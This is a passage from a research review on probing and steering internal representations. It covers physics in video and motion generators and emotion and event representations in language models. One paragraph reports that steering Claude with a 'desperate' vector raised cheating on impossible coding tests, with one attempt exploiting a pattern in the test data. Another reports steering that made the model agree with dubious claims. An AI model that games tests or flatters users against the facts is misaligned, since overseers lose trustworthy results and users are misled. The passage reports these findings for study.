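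*Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) gives some evidence of control over a whole scene. It found an artificial word that changes the camera's viewpoint in Stable Diffusion's pictures, which requires many parts of the picture to change together. However, the method also involved training on fewer than 100 three-dimensional scenes, which may have supplied part of the ability.

A more direct test would use a probe to read the direction of the light from the activations at each object while the image is being generated. In images with inconsistent shadows, the probe might find the same direction at every object, which would mean that the generator represents a single light but fails to render its effects correctly. If the probe found different directions, the inconsistency would already be in the representation.

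Researchers could then edit the direction at one object. If the other shadows turned to match, the generator would be applying a rule to the whole scene, at least in part. If only the nearest shadow moved, the generator would be handling the shadows separately. Such experiments are still uncommon. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for editing the activations of image generators, describes causal research on these models as fragmented and largely limited to isolated probes.

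## Looking for physics inside video models

Even if a video generator makes a ball fall at a constant speed, its activations might still contain the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or a signal that an event is impossible. To check, researchers need videos whose physics they know and a way to pass those videos through a generator that normally starts from noise.

### Possible and impossible clips

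Much of this research uses *IntPhys* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of computer-animated clips. In a typical clip, an object passes behind a screen. In the impossible versions, it vanishes there, changes shape, or comes out somewhere it couldn't have reached. The part of the benchmark with public labels has 90 scenarios, each with two possible and two impossible clips. All four clips share the same objects and setting, so a program can't identify the impossible ones from the scenery.

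Researchers score programs on these clips in two ways. In a per-video test, the program judges whether each clip is possible without comparing it to another. In a pairwise test, it gets a possible and an impossible clip from the same scenario and must pick the impossible one. Guessing gives 50% on both, but the pairwise test is easier because anything the two clips share affects the program's judgment of both equally.

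In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained on ordinary video. Its encoder turns video into a list of numbers (a representation), and its predictor estimates the representation of a part hidden during training, without having to generate the pixels of that part.

To test it, the team had V-JEPA predict the representation ẑ of the next few frames. They then encoded the frames that actually came next, which gave z, and measured the distance between the two:

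surprise = ‖ẑ − z‖

V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, even without training on IntPhys, while untrained copies of a similar network scored little better than chance. V-JEPA scored lower on two other benchmarks, with 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on tests of vanishing objects, but not on tests of solidity or on GRASP's collision tests.

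Garrido's team also tested VideoMAEv2, which learned by filling in missing pixels, and found it only marginally better than untrained networks. That looked discouraging for generators, which are also trained to produce accurate pictures. But surprise measures how well a network predicts, and the network's activations might contain information about physics that doesn't show up in its predictions.

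### Running a generator backwards

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found a way to test generators on the same clips. At each denoising step, a generator computes a direction v and moves the noisy latent Z a short distance along it. If time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished video), one step is

Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t)

The team encoded an IntPhys clip as a latent and ran the steps in reverse, from the finished clip back to noise:

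Z(t) ≈ Z(t + Δt) − Δt · v(Z(t + Δt), t + Δt)

This is approximate, because an exact reversal would use the direction at the earlier point, which the program hasn't reached yet. With 100 steps, it is accurate enough that running the generator forwards from the recovered noise reproduces the clip with minor flaws.

The generators were small open versions of Wan, LTX-Video and CogVideoX. Each is a transformer with about 30 blocks that run in sequence. For each block, Esmati's team averaged the output over the whole clip and trained a linear probe on 60% of the clips to tell possible from impossible ones. They tested the probes on the remaining 40%.

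The probes on Wan's smallest version (WAN-1.3B) averaged 81.27% across IntPhys and InfLevel at the point halfway between noise and video. Similar probes on the ViT-L model of V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA, averaged 71.36%. These are per-video scores, so they aren't comparable with the 98% that the first V-JEPA reached on pairs. Both scores are also averages over all blocks, which favours networks where probes do fairly well on every block. Wan's best block reached 88.9%.

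When the team probed the clean latents directly, accuracy was 50%. They concluded that the signal is absent from the generator's input and that the transformer constructs it. The paper's subtitle, "When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show", also claims that the activations contain physical knowledge that the generated videos don't show.

The experiment supports that further claim only indirectly. The impossible events came from a benchmark, so the probes show what Wan's activations contain when it processes a video of a ball vanishing, but not when it generates one. The signal was also much weaker on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor with moving cameras and more realistic scenes, where every generator and comparison network scored between about 55% and 68%.

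The result also depends on how accurately researchers run the generator backwards. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise reproduced the clip with only a mild loss of quality, but the probes' accuracy on Wan fell from 82% to 57%. Using 40 steps reversed most of that drop, and a more accurate 20-step method reversed some of it. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical signal is specific to the exact path the generator would follow from noise to video. A more modest explanation is that coarse steps lead to noisy latents that the network would not normally receive, and these produce unusual activations. On either explanation, a probe can fail because of how researchers obtained the activations, even when the reconstructed clip looks fine.

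### Readable blocks and sensitive blocks

The probes did best in the middle and later blocks, and in Wan they did best at block 22 of 30. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, where speed and acceleration become linearly decodable about a third of the way through the network.

To find out which blocks matter for the output, Esmati's team damaged them one at a time. During generation, they replaced a block's activations h with

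h + 0.5 σ(h) ε

where ε is random noise and σ(h) is the spread of the activations, so that every block received noise in proportion to its own scale. They ran the resulting video backwards and checked how much less plausible it looked to the probes. In Wan, the damage was greatest in the first nine blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5, where plausibility is harder to read.

This can happen because early blocks may compute things that later blocks need before any weighted sum of activations separates possible events from impossible ones. Similarly, in a long calculation by hand, a mistake in the second line spoils everything below it, but the answer only becomes readable near the end. By the time the answer is easy to read, later blocks may need only part of it, or may be able to recover from some noise. In Huang and Chang's classifier, too, the count was easiest to read where changing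 it made no difference.

But the damage may not have been specific to physics. Noise in an early block passes through more than 20 others and can spoil shapes and textures as well as events. The probes were trained on intact clips, so they might have scored any badly damaged video as implausible. Measuring general picture quality alongside plausibility would show whether some blocks affect events more than appearance.

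### Speed and gravity around a ball

A plausibility probe gives one answer for a whole clip, and that answer could come from many different cues. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) looked for particular physical quantities instead. They made 200 simulated videos each of a rolling ball, a collision and a ball in flight, so they knew every speed and momentum exactly. They also varied the strength of gravity between flights.

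They used larger generators than Esmati's team, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They added random noise to each latent instead of running the generator backwards, then passed the result through the network once and trained linear probes on the activations. They scored each probe by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe's predictions explain.

The results depended heavily on which parts of the video the probes used. A transformer keeps separate activations for each small patch of the latent. When Kneifl's team averaged the activations over the whole video, their probes on Wan explained little of the variation in gravity, with an R² of 0.13. Averaging only over the patches around the ball, about 1% to 2% of the total, raised R² to 0.92. Anyone who tried only the first method would have concluded that Wan barely represents gravity.

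Gravity can't be inferred from a single position, since it shows only in how the ball's speed changes. But predicting gravity from the activations for a single slice of time gave R² values between 0.41 and 0.81 in the three generators, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same slice of the clean latent. The networks had evidently combined information from several moments and stored it where the ball was.

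The probes also worked to some extent in new scenes, such as one with a rolling can instead of a ball. Without adjustment, their estimates were often on the wrong scale but mostly rose and fell with the true values. After the team corrected the scale using ten videos from each new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX. It was only 0.30 for a third generator, Open-Sora 2.0, although its probes had done well on the original scenes.

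These results are consistent with generators producing balls that fall at a constant speed. Kneifl's team read gravity from videos in which a ball was already accelerating. A generator may detect acceleration in a video but still fail to produce it when continuing a scene by itself. Kneifl and colleagues also note that their probes read the state of the scene and don't test whether the generator applies the law connecting one state to the next.

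### What stronger probes find

A linear probe cannot detect some information. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe with two stronger ones: a small neural network, and a probe with attention layers that can compare different moments in a clip. They tested all three probes on matched pairs of videos, mostly from InfLevel and GRASP, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly. Guessing independently on each video would get both right a quarter of the time.

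Three versions of V-JEPA scored 43% to 48% with linear probes and 92% to 95% with attention probes. The generator LTX-Video rose from 50% to 83%. VideoMAEv2 reached 90% with attention probes, though its surprise scores on the same benchmarks had been close to those of untrained networks. Much of the information was therefore in the activations, but linear probes could not recover it because they only take a weighted sum.

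It is harder to tell how much of the answer was already in the video model and how much the probe worked out. The attention probe was trained on almost 3,000 labelled pairs and could compare moments in a video itself, so it may have computed some of the answers from simpler information about where things were. Punzo and colleagues accept that the probe's greater capacity makes its success harder to interpret.

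On *IntPhys 2*, the stronger probes helped most networks but not LTX-Video, which scored just under 50% with either a linear or an attention probe. That is well above the one in six expected from random ranking, since a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored above both impossible ones. But LTX-Video trailed the other networks with the attention probe, whereas Esmati's team had found generators ahead with linear probes. The ranking depends on the probe and the benchmark, so neither study settles which kind of training produces the best representation of physics.

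### The generator's own estimate

Probes of this kind could help choose among videos before the generator has finished them. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026), Tang, Zhong and Ding start four videos from different noise and use a probe on the activations to narrow them to two, then one. But one could also judge early how a video will turn out by simply examining the estimate of the finished, noise-free video that the generator computes at every step.

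Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that studies claiming hidden knowledge should make this comparison. The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about something outside it. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the number easier to read, but it can't supply digits that the photograph doesn't determine.

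Let y be a fact about the finished output, such as how fast a jumper falls. Let I(y; X) be the mutual information, which measures how much X reduces one's uncertainty about y. At a given step, the network computes its activations a from the noisy input xₜ and the prompt u, and then computes the estimate x̂₀ from the activations and the noisy input. Therefore

I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; a, xₜ) ≤ I(y; xₜ, u)

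The first inequality means that the activations and noisy input always contain at least as much information as the estimate. In that sense, we can say that every diffusion model "knows more than it shows" without running an experiment.

The same theorem limits what Esmati's team could have found. Their generators computed every activation from the clean latent and the prompt, so no block can contain more information about whether the clip is possible than those two inputs do. If a probe detects plausibility in the activations, that information must already have been in the latent, in some form that the linear probe couldn't detect.

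A network can still make information easier to extract. Usable information measures how well a chosen family of readouts, such as linear probes, can predict a label. Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a network processes its input. Suppose that one number in a latent stays the same in possible videos, but jumps up by 1 in half of the impossible ones and down by 1 in the other half. A linear readout of the change that ranks upward jumps above the possible videos ranks downward jumps below them, and vice versa, so it gets half of the pairs of possible and impossible videos wrong. The absolute value of the change separates the videos perfectly.

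On this view, a claim of hidden knowledge should mean that the activations add usable information to the estimate. Ghorbani measures this by training one readout on the estimate alone and another on the estimate and activations together:

gain = R²(estimate + activations) − R²(estimate)

For readouts trained on squared error, one can convert the two scores into usable information:

½ ln [(1 − R²(estimate)) / (1 − R²(estimate + activations))]

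### Walking, floating and jumping

Ghorbani applied this test to models that turn a sentence into a few seconds of human movement. These models output joint positions, so a program can calculate balance and falling speed exactly, both for the final motion and for the estimate at any step. Ghorbani used two versions of MDM and one of MotionDiffuse to generate 9,000 motions from 250 prompts, and several thousand more from prompts that mostly describe jumps.

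The typical failure was a mild mismatch error. In otherwise ordinary walks, the whole body drifted several centimetres above the floor for about half a second while the legs kept moving normally.

The table shows how well different readouts, taken a fifth of the way through denoising, predicted the final motion in the 50-step version of MDM. Balance measures how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies inside or outside the area of support under the feet. Flight means neither foot is touching the floor. Its scores are AUC values, for which guessing gives 0.5. "Tuned" readouts are the better of a linear probe and a small neural network, with settings chosen on separate prompts.

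| Readout | Balance (R²) | Flight (AUC) | Fall rate of jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on one layer's activations | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of the activations | 0.863 | 0.971 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.428 |

The first two rows show the usual comparison in such studies. The probe on the activations does better every time, which suggests hidden knowledge. For balance and flight, however, this advantage disappears once the estimate gets an equally careful readout. Adding activations to the estimate gained at most 0.01 for these two properties in any of the three models. Ghorbani confirmed that the method could detect a gain of that size by planting an artificial signal in the activations.

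The result was different for the fall rate of jumps, where adding the activations raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428, a gain of about 0.08, or 0.063 units of usable information. The gain remained when the readout also received the prompt, and when it had to distinguish motions generated from the same prompt. The gain was about the same size in the other version of MDM. It was 0.025 in MotionDiffuse, where one of two repeat fits found no gain.

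The advantage also shrank quickly, to 0.043 by 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 by 60%, in both versions of MDM. It has to disappear by the end, because the last estimate determines the finished motion. So MDM's activations briefly contain information about a jump that its estimate doesn't yet show.

The estimate was enough to spot failures early. When it showed the body floating a fifth of the way through generation, the final motion floated about 80% of the time. Probes trained on the activations did no better overall, and stopping the bad samples early saved less than about a tenth of the computing time with either method.

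### Plausibility in the clean latent

Ghorbani also re-examined the finding that plausibility is absent from Wan's clean latent. A linear probe again failed to detect plausibility when the latent was averaged over the whole clip, as Esmati's team had averaged the activations. This is largely because averaging discards the order of events, and an object that disappears for part of a clip changes that order far more than it changes the average frame. But linear probes that kept the order of the frames also scored only 50% to 55% on pairs.

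Ghorbani then divided each frame into a four-by-four grid and calculated how much each cell changed from one moment to the next, ignoring whether the numbers went up or down. A linear probe on these changes got 78% of the pairs right. Calculating the changes involves no training, so the information about plausibility was already in the latent.

The per-video score was lower, at 62%. Esmati's 81.27% average for Wan also covers a second benchmark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the transformer probably makes plausibility much easier to read. Ghorbani doesn't dispute this. The experiment refutes only the idea that the transformer creates the information.

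A grid of local changes contains no objects and no rule that objects persist, but it can still identify most of the impossible clips in a pairwise test. Probes that find plausibility in a generator's activations may therefore be partly detecting sensitivity to sudden changes in one part of the picture, rather than a representation of what objects can do.

### Five checks for probing studies

Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that a generator knows more than it shows:

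1. Read the clean-sample estimate as carefully as the activations, with the same kinds of readout and the same tuning, and report what the activations add. Plant an artificial signal to make sure that the method would detect a real gain.
2. Compare outputs that share a prompt or a scene, so that a readout can't succeed by recognising the prompt. Repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data. In Ghorbani's pilot study, which had only 64 prompts, the balance calculated from the estimate beat the probe on the activations, and with more prompts the order reversed.
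3. Try simple fixed transforms of the input, as well as linear probes, before declaring that a property is absent from it.
4. Find out what makes the measured quantity vary. Ghorbani's first gravity score mostly reflected whether a body was floating or falling, which the estimate shows early, and said little about how fast it fell.
5. When using a probe to discard bad samples early, compare it with a check of the estimate, and work out how much even a perfect detector would save.

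By these standards, the gravity result of Kneifl's team is incomplete. They compared the activations with linear probes on the latent, but a program that tracked the ball in the decoded video could calculate its acceleration from its position at each moment. Their result shows that the networks make gravity easy to read at the ball, but not that the networks have information missing from the networks' own estimates.

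### What the challenge leaves open

Making information easy to read is still an achievement, and some definitions count it as representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, for example, require a simple function that works better on the activations than on the raw input. If "simple" means linear, the video generators meet this definition, because linear probes found gravity and plausibility in the activations and almost none of either in the latent. If a simple function can also include a fixed step, such as taking the size of a change, the gap for plausibility narrows. The evidence that the generators represent physics in this sense holds up against Ghorbani's challenge, but this is a weaker claim than that they construct physical knowledge their input lacks.

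The near-zero gains come from motion models with only eight layers, trained on a single collection of captioned human movement. Large video generators have several times as many layers and must represent objects, surfaces and light as well as bodies. In the video test, Ghorbani examined only the latent and didn't compare a video generator's activations with its clean-sample estimate. Ghorbani proposes repeating the full comparison on a generated video next, with the fall of a tracked object as the target. A stronger readout of the activations might also detect something that the ones used here missed.

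The tests on both sides of the dispute would miss a generator that represents the correct physics but fails to draw it. For example, a generator might represent that a body should be on the floor but draw it floating. Ghorbani's readouts predicted what the finished motion would be like, whether or not it was physically correct, so a good readout would predict floating. Esmati's probes classified clips that the generator hadn't made, so they wouldn't reveal the correct representation either. To find this kind of hidden competence, researchers would have to probe a generator while it makes a physical error and look for the correct state in its activations.

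### Steering the motion

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so some researchers have tried steering, which means changing the model's activations and observing the effect. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a linear probe on the fifth layer of VideoMAE to recognise impossible clips from the IntPhys benchmark, with 70% accuracy. Adding a large enough multiple of the probe's direction to the activations made the probe classify every clip as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every clip as possible.

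At the fifth layer, this outcome was guaranteed. If the probe has weights w and the clip's average activations are f, adding a step of size α along w changes the probe's score to

w · (f + αw/‖w‖) = w · f + α‖w‖

The score rises by α‖w‖ whatever the network has learned, so a large enough α will change any classification. Pushing at a later layer changed nothing because the probe reads the fifth layer, which later changes can't affect. This result therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physical representation sits in the fifth layer and before. Pushes at earlier layers did affect the probe's score, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee, but this shows only that the added direction survived a few layers of processing. VideoMAE's encoder also produces no video, so the experiment didn't test whether the push would change what happens in one.

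Kneifl's team ran a better test, because they judged the result by the generated video. They took 52 samples of starting noise from which each generator would make a ball roll left. During the first quarter of denoising, they pushed the activations in the direction their probe associated with rolling right, and separate software then tracked the ball. It rolled right in 45% of Wan's videos, 35% of CogVideoX's and 31% of Open-Sora's. Prompting for a ball that rolls right worked less well, with 30%, 2% and 4%. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction never made the ball roll right.

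The ball's direction in the generated videos therefore depends on something close to what the probe reads. After the opposite push, the ball should have rolled left, but the software could confirm this in only 77% of Wan's videos and 33% of Open-Sora's. In the others, the motion had become unclear or the tracking unreliable, so the push had probably disturbed more than the direction.

Kneifl and colleagues couldn't steer any of the other quantities. The probes that worked well for those quantities used averages over several patches, and adding an average direction to every patch spoiled the video before it changed the motion. Probes with separate weights for every patch would have needed many more videos to train. So they could read gravity from Wan's activations but couldn't test whether changing it there would make a generated ball fall differently.

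## What language models represent about mood and events

Researchers have had more success steering the tone of text than the physics of video. The experiments on tone bear on a possible cause of mismatch errors in stories. When a model continues the story of the widow shutting up her house, the next sentence should sound mournful and be consistent with her husband's death. A model that represents tone and events separately could write a mournful sentence that treats the husband as alive. If the model instead uses one representation of the situation for both, it would probably lose the mournful tone when it lost track of the death.

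### Changing the tone of a reply

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that set its tone. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told it not to use explicit emotion words. They then told Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to reply to each of the 480 descriptions six times, once each in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust.

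The six replies share a scenario and an outcome, so subtracting their average should cancel the events and leave what distinguishes the emotions. For emotion e and description i, the difference is

d(e, i) = h(e, i) − (1/6) Σ h(e′, i)

Here h is a layer's activations just before the reply begins, and the sum runs over all six emotions. Averaging d over the descriptions gives a direction for each emotion. When the team removed the instruction and added this direction to the activations, the model replied to new descriptions with the intended emotion 91% of the time.

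Next they looked for the neurons and attention heads that produce these directions. Zeroing just two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced an emotion's score, which measures how far the activations point in its direction. Zeroing as many as 128 made little further difference, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Part of the drop was guaranteed because the team had picked these neurons for pushing the activations in that direction, much as the arithmetic guaranteed Alam's result for VideoMAE.

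The text itself is better evidence. For each emotion, the team assembled a circuit of 560 neurons and attention heads spread across the network and stimulated it, again without an instruction. The replies had the intended tone 99.65% of the time. Telling the model which emotion to use worked 98.96% of the time, so the experiment is more useful as evidence of a mechanism than as a way to control tone.

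The circuits produced the intended tone even when it didn't suit the events. After good outcomes, the model sounded angry in 98.75% of the replies meant to be angry and sad in all of those meant to be sad. The tone of a reply can therefore change without any change in the events that prompted it.

These figures don't show that the replies made sense. GPT-4o-mini rated them and was instructed to focus on tone or attitude, not on whether the content was positive or negative. A reply full of contradictions could have passed, although the two-sentence limit left little room for them.

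The instructions in *Do LLMs “Feel”?* named the emotion, so the directions may partly encode an instruction to sound angry. This weakens a lay summary's argument that the differences in activations can only come from the emotion mechanism because the descriptions contain no emotion words. Stimulating the circuit may imitate such an instruction. That would still set the tone independently of the events, but a model might arrive at an angry tone differently when a scene calls for one.

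The result also varies between models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, adding the directions produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but each of the four negative emotions less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model harder to steer toward negative emotions.

### Emotional words and emotional situations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, and told it not to use the emotion's name or synonyms. For each emotion, the team averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also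 removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They call the results emotion vectors and do not claim that the model feels anything.

A story can avoid the word "grief" and still contain many words that often appear near it, such as "funeral" or "widow". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such vocabulary identifies a story's emotion. The test used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. Averaging them over a story discards word order, so the result can't represent who did what to whom. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used stories about 12 emotions that a smaller model had written from the same instructions. The averaged vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.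 A probe that finds grief in a model's activations may therefore be detecting little more than vocabulary.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, reached a more favourable conclusion using 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through a situation. In one, a table is set for two, but one plate is untouched, and across from it are a man's photograph and a small urn. Probes on six small models separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly. They were 1% to 7% worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than at doing the same for texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this to refute the idea that the models only spot keywords. The results do show that the models don't rely only on emotion words, but other words, such as "urn", are also strong clues. Keeman's baseline counted words from lists of emotional and positive or negative terms, so it would have missed the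 associations that Barenholtz's word vectors pick up.

A stricter test changes the situation while keeping almost all the words the same. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is dangerous. Early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before Claude's reply. Only one digit had changed, so a difference in emotional vocabulary can't explain the result. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such cases, and that these cases are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

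The Tylenol message is also a kind of mismatch, because it describes an alarming event in a cheerful tone. Claude's activations reflected the event. In a similar test, a user planned an anniversary party after a period when the marriage had been either good or hard. The description of the party was identical in both versions, but activations in the later layers still differed as the model read it. The emotion vectors therefore depend on what has happened as well as on the tone of the current words.

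Emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion that matters for the current phrase or the next one, rather than a character's lasting mood. When a text mentions someone again, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers. A probe trained to find a lasting emotional state did well on dialogues made for that purpose, but its strongest responses to ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.

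A page of mournful prose may thus depend on the model repeatedly retrieving the mood through attention. The model could retrieve the mood correctly each time without retrieving the reason for it, such as the husband's death. The experiments don't show that this happens, but they make it plausible.

### What steering changes besides tone

Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with emotion vectors changed its choices as well as its tone. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 points would increase an activity's chance of being chosen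 over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%, and a fall of 303 would reduce it to 15%.

Steering also changed Claude's factual claims. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally answered that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and it suggested testing the belief by painting something specific and dated. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the typical activation size, Claude told the user that their art connects past, present and future "in ways beyond understanding". Subtracting the vector made the reply blunter and more sceptical than usual. Over a larger set of prompts, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude agree more readily with dubious claims.

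The "desperate" vector could change behaviour without an obvious change of tone. The team gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude's cheating rose from about 5% of attempts when they subtracted the vector to about 70% when they added it. In one steered attempt, Claude wrote code that exploited a pattern in the test data, but its text showed no sign of desperation.

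An emotion vector can therefore change what a model asserts as well as its tone, but it may do so without changing how the model represents the facts. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along two dimensions of emotion, pleasantness and intensity. This changed the tone of the text and how often the models refused requests or flattered users. The researchers' explanation is that words typical of refusing and words typical of complying have different emotional associations, so steering directly changes the probability of each. If that is right, the "loving" vector may have made agreeable words more likely while Claude still represented the user's belief as false.

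The same effect could cause a contradiction in a story. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to words that fit the plot and 2% to a word that contradicts it. Steering towards a tone adds an amount δ to the contradictory word's score, before the model converts its scores to probabilities. The odds of choosing that word then become

new odds = old odds × e^δ

If δ is 2, the odds rise from 0.020 to 0.151, which is a probability of 13%. In the widow's story, a push towards tenderness might make the model more likely to write that "her husband" carries the suitcases, even though the model still represents him as dead. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a stronger tone could produce wrong events without damaging the model's representation of what has happened.

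### From events to emotions

Steering an emotion can change a model's statements about events. Psychologists usually study the opposite direction. According to appraisal theory, emotions follow from judgements about a situation, called appraisals, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible. People are likely to feel angry if a guest breaks their vase, and guilty if they break someone else's.

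Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model uses such judgements. They used 6,800 descriptions of events, each by a writer who had named their own emotion and rated the event on 23 appraisals. The models had to choose the writer's emotion from 13 options. The team analysed only the cases where a model agreed with the writer, so the results concern how models succeed at the task.

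In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, they trained a probe to predict each appraisal from the activations. The directions of related appraisals overlap, so the team kept only the part of each direction v that the others couldn't account for:

z = v − Pv

Pv is the part of v that can be written as a weighted sum of the other appraisals' directions. The team then added a multiple of z to the activations at layer 9 of 16.

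The model's answers changed as the theory predicts. Increasing pleasantness led to more answers of joy and pride, and decreasing it led to more sadness, guilt and anger. Strengthening the judgement that someone else was responsible produced more anger, and weakening it produced more guilt. The results for responsibility are more informative, because pleasantness is almost an emotion itself. The event's description stayed the same, so the changes came from how the model represented the event.

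This model's choice of emotion seems to depend partly on how it represents the event, which counts against a complete separation of tone from events. But the model only had to name an emotion, which is much easier than writing a scene that conveys one. Tak and colleagues also caution that the appraisals may merely correlate with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals instead.

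Where in the network the intervention works may be relevant to mismatch errors. The same intervention gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. The directions for appraisals and emotions were also most alike in the early layers and nearly unrelated by the last layer. If larger models work the same way while writing, the events would help determine the emotion partway through the network, and later layers could then express that emotion without using the events again.

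### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether models notice when a story's events conflict. They used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had developed 18 of the pairs for experiments on reading, and the team wrote seven more with help from Claude. The two versions of a story differ only in a passage near the beginning. In one, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other, she never worries about her diet. Later, in both versions, she orders a cheeseburger and fries.

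The team trained linear probes to distinguish the two versions of a story using the models' activations at the end of the cheeseburger sentence, and again at the end of the story. They kept both versions of a story together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on one version after training on the other. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. The table shows the probes' accuracy (chance is 50%) and the average ratings.

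| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the story's end | Rating of coherent version | Rating of incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

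At the contradiction, the probes were right at least 80% of the time in every model, but by the end of the story their accuracy had fallen by 12 to 25 percentage points. The models' ratings were often even less accurate. Qwen2.5 7B gave the two versions almost identical scores, although a probe could separate them well at the contradiction. Llama3.1 70B distinguished them most clearly, but it still gave the incoherent stories an average of 4.61, slightly on the coherent side of neutral.

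The last two models in the table reason before they answer. Reasoning didn't reliably help, and Qwen3 8B sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man who exercises before and after his walks.

The contradictions also had little effect on the models' ratings of story quality, which differed by at most 0.39 points between the two versions on the same scale. Like the GPT models in Heilig's rating tests, these models would make poor graders of stories.

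The decline by the end of the story doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the contradiction. De Langis and colleagues point out that the information may stay in the activations for the cheeseburger sentence, where attention can still reach it, without being copied to the last token. The emotion vectors in Claude seem to work similarly. Some incoherent stories received low ratings, which suggests that a model can sometimes retrieve the information when asked. But models often don't seem to retrieve it, judging by the nearly equal scores from Qwen2.5 7B.

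A probe also has advantages over a model that is rating a story. The researchers knew which sentence contained the possible contradiction and applied the probe to it, and the probe had learned from labelled examples. The model had to find the problem and decide how much it mattered.

### Broken settings and broken characters

In ten of the story pairs, an event conflicts with the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. In the other 15, a character's behaviour conflicts with an established trait, as when Mary orders meat. The probes generally did better on conflicts with the setting. The models also assigned the contradictory sentence a lower probability, relative to the coherent one, when it conflicted with the setting than when it conflicted with a trait.

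De Langis and colleagues suggest that general knowledge helps with settings. Rain is rare in any desert, so a model can learn from its training data that the two don't go together. Mary's cheeseburger order is odd only because of what the story has said about her, so a model that relies on typical patterns could miss it. The widow's husband is a similar case, because husbands often carry suitcases and we know only from the story that this one is dead.

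The team contrasts this with people, who took about as long to read the crucial sentence in both kinds of story (1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits). That comparison is weak because it doesn't show how much a contradiction slowed readers in each kind of story, which the team had too little data to test. The difference in the models' responses is also tentative, because it is based on only ten pairs of one kind of story and 15 of the other.

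### Surprise or contradiction

The probes may have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A simple measure of surprise is perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the words it read. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

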